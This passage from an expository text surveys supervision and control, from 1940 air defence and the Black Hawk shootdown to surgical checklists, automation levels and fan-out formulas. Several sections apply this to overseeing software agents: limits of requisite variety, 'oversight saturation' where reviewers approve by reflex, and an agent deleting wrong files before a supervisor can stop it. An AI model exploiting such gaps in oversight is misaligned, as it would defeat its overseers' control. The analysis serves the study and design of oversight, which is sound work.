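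Stanton and colleagues attribute the result to the task. ELICIT has one fixed answer, which somebody has to assemble from scattered pieces of information, and a star network suits that. Players who were free to organise themselves found a suitable structure, which happened to resemble the one the experimenters had imposed on the other teams. The results are weak evidence about tasks whose answer keeps changing, such as fighting an enemy or a fire.

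### British air defence in 1940

Fighter Command, which defended Britain against German bombers in 1940, had a task of that kind. Its Chain Home radar stations could detect aircraft well out to sea, but a single station measured distance much better than direction, so neighbouring stations could report the same raid in different places. Early tests had shown that reports went out of date before they reached the fighters, because a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than three miles in a minute.

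Robert Watson-Watt, who led the radar work, treated reporting as part of the invention. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes how he set up a group in 1937 that worked with the RAF on turning raw radar readings into something usable, while trials at Biggin Hill airfield tested the guiding of fighters from the ground. By the summer of 1940 a warning went through these steps:

1. Radar stations telephoned their readings to the Filter Room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters near London.
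2. Staff there compared the readings, worked out which belonged to the same raid and produced a single track. Bentley Priory Museum explains that they passed it to operations rooms at headquarters and at two lower levels, Groups and Sectors.
3. The Group, which covered a region, chose which squadrons would meet the raid.
4. A Sector controller launched those squadrons and steered them by radio until the pilots saw the enemy.

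The leader in the air decided how to attack. Once the bombers had crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked them by eye, because the Chain Home radars faced out to sea.

Filtering in one place greatly reduced communication. If twenty radar stations each had to warn fifty squadrons, they would need a thousand links, but with a central room they would need only seventy. In the terms of Alberts and Hayes, Fighter Command distributed information widely, since all three levels worked from the same filtered tracks, but kept tight control of who talked to whom. It gave each decision to the people who could see enough to make it, because a pilot could not see a raid fifty miles off and a controller could not see which bomber was exposed.

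Britain entered the war with radar, telephones and control rooms, but could not yet reliably tell its own aircraft from the enemy's. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, a radar fault raised a false alarm. Controllers sent up fighters, those fighters appeared on radar as further raiders, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing a pilot.

Germany also had good radar, but in 1940 it had no national system for filtering radar reports and distributing them to fighters. Its Freya sets, in service from 1939, could detect aircraft at 120 kilometres and, unlike the fixed masts of Chain Home, could turn to follow them. In December 1939 a Freya station detected 22 British Wellington bombers over the North Sea, and German fighters intercepted them and shot down twelve. According to the publisher Haynes, the Germans knew about British radar but did not appreciate how much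 the control system added to it. They bombed RAF airfields to destroy fighters on the ground, which also endangered the Sector operations rooms, most of which were on those airfields.

The comparison shows that good radar did not by itself produce an air defence system, but not how much of the British success in 1940 came from organisation. Germany was attacking that summer, so it had far less need of a national defence, and it had only a handful of Freya sets when the war began. It started building its own radar-controlled defences against night bombers later in 1940, once British raids gave it a reason to. The British were also fighting over their own territory, where a pilot who baled out could fly again. Their organisation itself depended on equipment, especially a dedicated telephone network. A fair test would require two air forces with the same aircraft, radar and task, only one of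 which had a filter room, and no such pair exists. The closest comparison is Britain before and after it introduced the filter room, but its radar was improving over the same period.

Fighter Command is still an awkward case for Alberts and Hayes, because it was highly centralised even though its situation changed by the minute. The most likely explanation is that the problem was familiar, since the RAF had spent years rehearsing it and knew in advance who would need which information.

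### Central control or local discretion

The American sociologist Charles Perrow approached the same choice by studying industrial accidents. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, classifies systems by two properties. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no good moment to pause. In a *complex* system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see directly.

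| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids: central control | Nuclear and chemical plants: need both |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices: either works | Universities, research firms: local discretion |

A tightly coupled system needs central control because nobody has time to confer or improvise, and everyone has to carry out a planned response exactly. A complex system needs local discretion because only the people on the spot can notice an odd combination of faults, and they must be free to investigate it slowly. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its operators have to obey at once and also think for themselves. Perrow concluded that no organisation could do both, and that serious accidents in such systems were "normal", meaning bound to happen eventually. He thought society should give up nuclear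 power and nuclear weapons.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve an electrical signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Their trainers had warned them against overfilling the system but had not foreseen this situation, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water when the reactor needed more.

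The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents his theory predicted. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Jets take off and land close together on a short deck, among fuel and weapons, and the navy constantly replaces the crew, many of whom are barely out of school. In quiet periods the crew follow rank and the manual. During intense flying, senior officers defer to whoever knows most about the problem at hand, including their juniors. In certain emergencies the crew switch to roles they have rehearsed. Anyone who sees a danger on the deck can stop a landing, whatever their rank.

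If this account is right, a crew need not meet both demands in Perrow's dilemma at once. It can obey strictly at one time and use its own judgement at another, as long as everybody recognises the signal to change. In the terms of Alberts and Hayes, decision rights on the carrier move several times a day while the organisation chart stays the same. Fire brigades do something similar when they allow any firefighter to call an emergency evacuation.

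Perrow's supporters have two good answers. The first is that a carrier has more slack than a reactor. The deck crew can wave an aircraft off, a tanker can refuel it in the air, and it can divert to an airfield ashore if one is near. The second is that the Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records, so it had no failures for comparison and could not show which habits had prevented accidents. Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of American nuclear weapons operations, where discipline was strict and safeguards were plentiful. He found a series of near-accidents, and organisations that had sometimes covered up their mistakes instead of learning from them.

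Neither side measured coupling or complexity. Perrow placed each system in his table by judgement, so a critic who disagrees with where he put aircraft carriers can move them to another cell. Even on the Berkeley account, moving authority safely takes constant practice and several people watching the same thing, so an organisation that has cut its staff to the minimum cannot get the same result by announcing that anyone may speak up.

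### The variety a supervisor has to match

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, gave a more general reason in the 1950s why a single controller may not be enough. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing software agents in companies, summarises his law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it has to absorb. A thermostat connected only to a heater can deal with a cold night, but it needs another response, such as an air conditioner, to deal with a heatwave.

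Suppose a system can go wrong in twelve ways, a supervisor has three possible responses, and no response has the same effect on two different faults. Whatever the supervisor chooses, there will be at least four different results, because twelve divided by three is four. To get the same acceptable result every time, the supervisor would need twelve responses.

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who built on Ashby, described two ways of closing the gap. An organisation can reduce the variety that reaches its managers, as the Filter Room did when it turned a mass of radar readings into a few tracks. It can also multiply the effect of what the managers do, as the Sector controllers did when they turned one order from the Group into many changes of course. These options are close to van Creveld's choice between needing less information and processing more. Beer also wanted an alarm channel,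 like a firefighter's mayday call, to carry severe signals straight to the top without filtering, since a manager who sees only summaries will be slow to learn of a disaster.

Telukunta and colleagues argue that Ashby's law rules out the unaided supervision of software agents. They want auditors to check that the variety of the human supervisors, multiplied by whatever amplification their tools give them, at least equals the variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak. This variety is hard to count, because an agent's possible behaviours have no natural list and only the differences that affect the outcome matter.

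If pressing a stop button always leaves everything safe, that one response deals with every fault, and the arithmetic of twelve faults and three responses does not apply. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records on the old server and some on the new one, and the supervisor then needs further responses to repair the damage.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of pilotless aircraft, give the usual formula:

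FO = NT / IT + 1

The number of machines one person can supervise, FO, is NT / IT + 1. Neglect time, NT, is how long a machine can run by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, IT, is how long the supervisor needs to restore it. If a machine can run alone for 20 minutes and needs 4 minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to five other machines while it runs, which makes six in total. The supervisor returns to the first machine after 24 minutes, just as it needs attention again. A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver can supervise only one by this formula.

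This is a best case, in which no machine ever waits. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each machine in the example waits 6 minutes for attention, the answer falls to 20 / (4 + 6) + 1, or three.

Machines wait when the supervisor is busy with another one, or when the supervisor loses situation awareness and does not notice that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation. Twelve people, most with some flying experience, each supervised four aircraft that were attacking air defences. Three people worked with each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, operators read the schedule in a table. At the highest, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

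Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds unnoticed. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. The cut was smallest at the highest level and largest at the level just below it, where the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators there became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the percentages are rough, with three people at each level, but operators' failure to notice waiting aircraft caused much more delay than their workload did.

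### What the formula leaves out

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and picking one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first part grows with the size of the team, and the second grows as the robots' situations diverge. Interaction time therefore depends on the team as well as the robot, and a figure of 4 minutes measured with two robots will be too low for six.

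Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time as how long a simulated robot could run before it got stuck, and found that this figure was consistently too high. People redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model that separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor believes it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. The new model predicts that actual fan-out falls further short of their estimates as the supervisor's belief and the robot's ability diverge.

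Fan-out can also underestimate how many robots one person can supervise. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to study robots whose neglect and interaction times vary, with a scheduling rule deciding which one the human serves next. The maximum team size was always at least as large as fan-out predicts. This is compatible with Cummings and Mitchell's result, since a good schedule helps a supervisor who knows which machines need attention, but the people in their simulation often did not know.

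*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several software agents that share one human who is only sometimes available. An agent that needs an answer leaves its question pending and continues with work that does not depend on the answer. It can also keep searching the records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. The 6-minute wait in the example might then waste very little time, provided the agent correctly judges which work does not depend on the answer.

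The formula also describes independent machines that the supervisor handles one at a time, but a supervisor can instead organise machines into groups. American civil rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. Yet *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, 2023) reports field exercises in which one person commanded a hundred mixed air and ground robots. The commander chose a "play" for a group of robots and made small adjustments, which Oregon State University compares to a quarterback's job in American football. Estimates of the commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded. This fits van Creveld's argument, because giving orders to groups reduced the information and attention that each robot needed.

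A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't distinguish good attention from bad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers tire and begin to approve by reflex, possibly long before anything visibly fails. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each agent and approves everything, and the neglect time is 20 minutes, the formula gives a span of 41 agents. An organisation that measured interaction time from its own logs would therefore calculate its largest span of supervision when its reviewers were no longer checking the work properly.

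Finally, fan-out counts how many machines a person can keep working acceptably, which may be more than the person can stop in time. Suppose an agent begins deleting the wrong files and the intervention window is 2 minutes. If agents wait 6 minutes on average for attention, the supervisor will usually be too late, even with only the three agents that the formula allows. To stop the agent in time, the supervisor needs an alarm that takes priority over other waiting agents, or a rule that makes the agent ask before deleting anything.

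## Procedures and how they drift

At the warehouse fire, the person at the door calls a crew out when their air falls to a set pressure. Someone chose that pressure beforehand, with time to work out how much air a tired firefighter uses on the way to the door, and added a margin. A procedure stores a decision so that people with little time and a poor view can use the judgement of someone who had more time and a better view.

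A stored decision is quick to use because the person at the door only compares a reading with a number, and doesn't have to argue with a crew leader who wants two more minutes. Procedures also make people predictable to each other. An officer who knows the recall pressure can estimate when the front crews will leave and send in a relief crew without asking anyone. In van Creveld's terms, the procedure reduces the need for information.

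A fixed recall rule reduces flexibility, as Pigeau and McCann argue every form of control does. A crew one room away from a trapped child gets the same recall as a crew that has found nothing. The brigade can write exceptions, but the number of cases grows quickly. If the right action depended on ten yes-or-no facts about a fire, there would be 1,024 combinations, too many to write instructions for or remember in the smoke.

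Workers can exploit such gaps by working to rule, as in Pigeau and McCann's example of the assembly line. British railway staff did this in a pay dispute in April 1972, disrupting trains across the country while following their employer's rulebook. They also refused overtime, so gaps in the rules may not account for all of the disruption. Still, following the rulebook would not have been a threat if it had covered all the work.

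### Handing over a track or a circuit

Railways leave a good deal to their staff's judgement but are strict about a few steps, including the transfer of authority over a piece of track. Stanton and colleagues studied such transfers in British control rooms. Their method, described in Stanton and Baber's *The Ergonomics of Command and Control*, combines observation, interviews and a breakdown of the tasks. The researchers use these to draw three networks, which show the order of the tasks, who talks to whom, and what knowledge people use and share. They tried the method on three scenarios from the British rail industry.

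A signaller controls the trains on a line from a control room that may be miles away. When a maintenance team needs to work on the track, the signaller gives it up to them in steps:

1. The person in charge of the work telephones the signaller, and they agree exactly where the closed stretch begins and ends.
2. The signaller checks that the stretch is empty, sets the signals leading to it to danger and keeps them there.
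3. The team places its own protection on the track, such as marker boards and small explosive charges that go off under a wheel to warn a driver who has passed a signal by mistake.
4. The signaller hands over the line. Both people write down the details and the time, and one reads them back to the other.
5. To return the line, the person in charge confirms that everyone and everything is clear of it.

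During the few hours between the fourth and fifth steps, the signaller may not send a train through without permission from the person in charge of the work. That person is beside the track and holds the decision rights over that stretch.

Electricity grid staff follow much the same procedure when they isolate a high-voltage circuit. A control engineer, again at a distance, tells staff at the substation which switches to open and in what order. They repeat each instruction, carry it out and report back. They lock the switches open and connect the dead circuit to earth, so that the current has a safe path if somebody energises it by mistake. A senior person on site then gives the maintenance team a written permit, and the control engineer may not restore the current until the team has signed it back.

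In both systems, one party holds the authority at any moment, and both parties know which. The procedures also guard against forgetting, since the signals stay at danger even if the signaller forgets the team, and the padlocks stay on even if the control engineer does.

Stanton and colleagues went on to compare control rooms in the emergency services, in civilian services such as rail and the grid, and in the armed forces. They described the work in all of them with the same seven activities: receiving information, planning, rehearsing, communicating, requesting, monitoring and reviewing. Command was mostly planning to achieve a mission, and control was mostly reacting to events. The shared activities suggest that a handover procedure that works in one kind of control room may be worth trying in another. But the activities are so general that they would also describe work in a busy restaurant,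 and the researchers did not measure how often handovers go wrong.

Control rooms also differ in who talks to whom. Stanton and Baber describe an analysis of three fire service and three police scenarios that found three basic types of communication network, some of which seemed to work better in some scenarios than in others. Another study they summarise followed the users of a weather forecasting system that could not keep up with changes in their work. The users coped with cheat sheets, sticky notes, programs they wrote themselves and private databases, in effect creating small procedures that the designers of the official one had never seen.

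### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have provided the best measurements of what a new procedure achieves. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses to go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong.

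Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when nearly every hospital in a province of 13 million people adopted a checklist within about two years. Its results were very different from those of the earlier study.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
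| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Start of the "after" period | First week of use | Three months after introduction |
| Source of the results | A trained data collector in each hospital | Routine administrative records |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The odds of death fell by an estimated 9 per cent, but the data are compatible with a range from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. That range includes a real benefit, but not a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

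Differences between the patients explain only part of the gap. About 60 per cent of the Ontario operations were on people who went home the same day, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight hospitals, and such patients rarely die. But Urbach and colleagues also looked separately at patients who stayed in hospital, and their death rate went from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which was not a significant change either. The results for deaths are closer if we count only the four rich-country hospitals in the earlier study, where the rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent and the fall could have been due to chance. The results for complications still conflict, because the complication rate in those four hospitals fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent.

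How the hospitals introduced the checklist may matter more. In the earlier, eight-hospital study, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told the leaders where their hospital was weak, sent a training video and visited every site. In Ontario, the health ministry announced that it would publish each hospital's rate of checklist use. Nearly all the hospitals there ran some educational programme, but nobody required formal team training. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or a much broader set of checks.

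The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations once publication had begun. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted those figures. In one Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77 per cent for patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall for the rest. As Urbach and colleagues point out, that comparison exaggerates the checklist's benefit, since a team is most likely to skip steps when a patient is bleeding badly and already likely to die. The Dutch figures are therefore better evidence that staff leave compulsory checklists unfinished than that finishing them saves lives.

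In one of the poorer hospitals in the earlier study, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The checklist seems to have worked there by getting staff to do something they had been omitting. In one of the rich hospitals, staff were already carrying out all six of the measured safety steps in 94 per cent of operations, and this did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Perhaps the introductions and briefings helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal briefings before, or perhaps staff took more care because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff in the other rooms also knew about the study.

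Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that continued without a checklist. Haynes and colleagues thought they could not assign the checklist to only some operating rooms, because staff would carry the habits into the others. Urbach and colleagues reply that researchers could have assigned whole hospitals at random. The Ontario result is the better guide for a government about to order a checklist, because it shows what such an order achieved, but it does not show that the checklist is useless to a team that wants to use it.

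The timing of the two studies fits a more general worry that people follow procedures less carefully over time. Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week, when the pauses were new and everyone was paying attention, while Urbach and colleagues left three months for the routine to settle. If a checklist slowly turns into a form that a nurse fills in, a later count will find a smaller effect. No one has shown that this happened in Ontario, but investigators have documented a similar change in detail in air operations over Iraq.

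### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and banned Iraqi aircraft from the airspace above them. An American radar aircraft, the AWACS, tracked and directed coalition flights. It also carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the ground-based air staff and could stop an attack. Air Force fighters patrolled the no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to Kurdish towns.

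On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks entered the zone, landed at Zakhu, near the border, and then took off for Irbil, deep inside the zone. About an hour after the helicopters entered, two F-15 fighters arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. The lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact on his radar and reported it to the AWACS, where a controller replied that he had nothing there. After a second report, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. The F-15s' electronic identification system gave no steady friendly reply. Each pilot then flew past once, one looking for three to four seconds and the other for two to three. They mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, fired a missile each, and killed all 26 people on board.

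The coalition had rules to prevent this. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, and *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, together show how far each unit had moved away from the rules or from the normal arrangement.

| Unit | Rule or normal arrangement | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crews | Enter only after fighters have checked the zone, then switch to the zone's radio frequency and identification code | Entered first and kept the outside frequency and code |
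| AWACS controllers | Pass each aircraft from the en route controller to the zone controller at the border | Left helicopters with the en route controller |
| Experts flying with the new AWACS crew | Watch the crew and explain local practice | One took a break in the galley and the other took a nap |
| F-15 pilots | Report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element | Spoke only to the controllers |
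| Planning staff | List the day's flights, with times, in a daily order | Wrote "as required" for the helicopters |

Most of these departures had a sensible reason. The helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that commanders had exempted them from waiting for the fighters. They usually stayed close to the border, so passing them to another controller and back for a few minutes' flying seemed a waste of effort. Their schedules changed with the day's needs, so the planners often had no times to list. Black Hawk pilots commonly used the outside code in the zone, and no one had told them it was wrong. The commander of the operation testified that his staff had presented the use of the outside radio frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios.

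On 14 April the effects combined. The F-15 pilots did not know about the exemption, so they believed that no friendly aircraft could be ahead of them. The zone controller was not following the helicopters, and the en route controller, who was, thought they were still near the border. The helicopter crews had reported their destination by a code name, which the en route controller did not recognise or look up. When mountains hid the helicopters from radar, their symbol disappeared from the AWACS screens.

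The AWACS received friendly identification signals from the helicopters, beginning about seven minutes before the shootdown and becoming continuous for two of those minutes, but nobody acted on them. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, an encyclopedia article, the controllers' supervisor answered "No one is responsible" when investigators asked him who had been responsible for tracking the helicopters.

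### Why nobody noticed

The commander of the whole operation had checked in person and believed that the arrangements worked. He often flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks, where the AWACS seemed to him to be following the flight properly. He was also an active F-16 pilot and saw the helicopters' schedules in the F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every pilot saw them. Leveson and colleagues explain that the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15s never flew such missions, and the head of their squadron had not asked for them.

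Other channels that might have carried a warning had closed. After a reorganisation in 1991, nobody filled the post that had linked the Army's planners with the air staff. The helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. In October 1993 helicopter pilots complained that fighters kept locking their radar on to them. The pilots said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

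Scott Snook, a US Army officer, made this accident the subject of his book *Friendly Fire* (2000) and called its cause practical drift, the slow departure of everyday practice from written procedure. His account has four stages:

1. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which many units depend closely on one another.
2. On most days the units hardly affect each other, and the rules seem to cost time for no benefit.
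3. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work. The new habits do no harm, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job.
4. One day the units suddenly depend on one another again. Each acts by its local habits and expects all the others to be following the original rules.

The last stage matters most in the theory, because the departures would have been much less dangerous if every unit had known how the others really worked. A fighter pilot who knew that helicopters went in early would have looked for them. Snook borrows the idea of coupling from Perrow but lets it change over time, so an organisation can spend years loosely coupled and minutes tightly coupled.

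Some of what went wrong came from faults in the procedures rather than from drift, and perfect obedience would not have corrected them. Leveson and colleagues point out that nobody had written a procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone, so the controllers were filling a gap as best they could. Even on the right frequency, the helicopters could not have talked to the F-15s unless the fighters turned off their anti-jamming mode. The written order told fighter pilots to do that for several types of aircraft but left out Black Hawks.

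Unchallenged habits did not explain the F-15 pilots' behaviour either. Officials of the operation told GAO that F-15 crews had so many lapses in flying discipline that the air staff called a safety meeting. They also described an intense rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown and were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s.

The evidence has limits. Many of the witnesses faced possible prosecution, and the pilots' accounts changed within days. Like all accident investigators, Snook worked backwards from a disaster. Local habits also drift in thousands of organisations that never have a disaster, so his study cannot show how often drift is dangerous or how often it improves on a bad rule. It does suggest that managers should look for drift at the points where one unit relies on another to follow the rules.

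### When approval is a real check

Under the coalition's written order, the F-15 pilots should have told the Airborne Command Element about the unidentified aircraft, who could then have let them continue or stopped them. Officials told GAO that this step was meant to slow down a possible engagement so that the air staff could check the facts.

The arrangement had worked about a week earlier, when the officer on duty overheard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He had determined that the aircraft was outside the zone and suspected a trap, so he told the pilots to stop. When several calls got no response, he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base, and they went. That evening some F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". His superior, the director of operations, told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final.

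On 14 April the officer on duty heard the pilots announce that they were going to identify the helicopters by eye, and he began to work out a plan in case it was a trap. He later testified that he did not intervene because he did not think the pilots had committed to an attack and did not expect them to act so fast. The accident board thought the pilots had reason to believe that he was listening. So he was waiting for a request, while they could take his silence as permission. GAO could not say whether a direct call would have changed the outcome.

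This case differs most clearly from the railway handover in what happens if nobody answers. A signaller who hears nothing from the maintenance team keeps the signals at danger, and no train runs, whereas the F-15 pilots could fire without an answer and did so. An approval step is a real check only if the action waits for an explicit yes. If the action goes ahead unless somebody objects, the approver has to notice the problem, understand it and speak within the intervention window.

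Approvers also need information of their own. The officer who stopped the earlier attack knew where the Iraqi aircraft was. An approver who has only the requester's description can check whether the request is consistent but not whether it is true. The two F-15 pilots had a similar problem. The leader asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi, and the wingman replied "Tally two". The leader took this as agreement, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The signaller and the track team avoid this by repeating the exact limits of the closed stretch, which gives them a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

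An approver also needs time. There was plenty in the zone, because the helicopters were slow and threatened nobody. An official on the ground that day calculated that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. The pilots created the hurry. People who ask for approval can, without breaking any rule, rush the approver so much that a careful answer is impossible.

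Refusing must also be a normal part of the job, because approvers who face an argument every time they refuse, and never when they approve, will learn to approve. After the earlier incident the pilots questioned the officer's nerve, and if his superior had not supported him, the next officer might have hesitated to refuse. A nurse who stops an experienced surgeon because the team has skipped the introductions is in a similar position.

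Organisations find it hard to see when approval has become careless, because the records of a careful approver and a careless one look almost identical. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a supervisor who approves them all without reading them will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people who approve the actions of software agents. Ontario's reported checklist compliance of 98 per cent or more has this weakness too, since it shows that staff marked the checklist as done but not whether anybody stopped to listen.

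Extra approval steps can cause the same oversight saturation that affects people who review the work of software agents, and they give the people waiting more reason to press for quick approval. A railway maintenance team needs the signaller's agreement to take the line and has to confirm that it is clear before giving it back, but the team does not call the signaller about each rail it replaces.

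## Automation, displays and the operator

Engineers who automate a task have to decide what the machine will do if its operator does nothing. The same choice arises when a person gets no answer. A railway signaller's signals stay at danger in that case, whereas the F-15 pilots over Iraq could still fire.

In 1978 the American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older research on automated aircraft and factories, gives a later version of their scale.

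| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Can object |
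| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | Waits to hear |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

At level 5 of automation, the machine stops if the operator falls asleep, but at level 6 it carries on. Level 6 was the highest level in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of pilotless aircraft.

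The scale describes how a person and a computer share one decision, but most jobs contain several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These are close to the steps of Lawson's control loop, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. In a hospital, a monitor can measure a patient's pulse and blood pressure, software can make a diagnosis from the readings, other software can recommend a drug, and a pump can deliver it. A ward might automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a doctor, or leave the diagnosis to the doctor and automate the dose.

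Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers decide how much to automate by first considering the effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be.

Some people who tried to apply levels of automation gave up on them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe airlines that wrote strict definitions of the levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately and in many combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody did. The levels still help with a single decision, such as whether to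 fire a missile.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the operator. It deals mainly with industrial plants in which a computer normally ran the process and a person had to take over when conditions were abnormal. The designers of such plants often regarded the operator as unreliable and wanted to automate as much of the work as possible. This left the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tended to be the difficult ones.

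Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer do the job may be a beginner again. When this operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

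Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly must either decide with very little information or spend time finding out what is happening. Olsen and Wood counted a similar delay as part of interaction time in the fan-out formula, but a failing chemical plant, unlike a stuck robot, may get worse during the delay.

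Monitoring is difficult even for an operator who only has to watch and call a supervisor when necessary. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings every hour to keep them alert, but people can copy out numbers without taking them in.

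Bainbridge thought that asking people to monitor a computer's decisions was a more serious problem. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the calculation as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, the operator has no good basis for overruling the computer.

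A good automatic controller can hide a fault. Suppose a tank has a growing leak and a controller opens the inlet valve a little further every hour to keep the level constant. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops quickly. Bainbridge concluded that the automation should itself watch for unusual movements, such as the valve's gradual opening, and that automatic systems should fail obviously.

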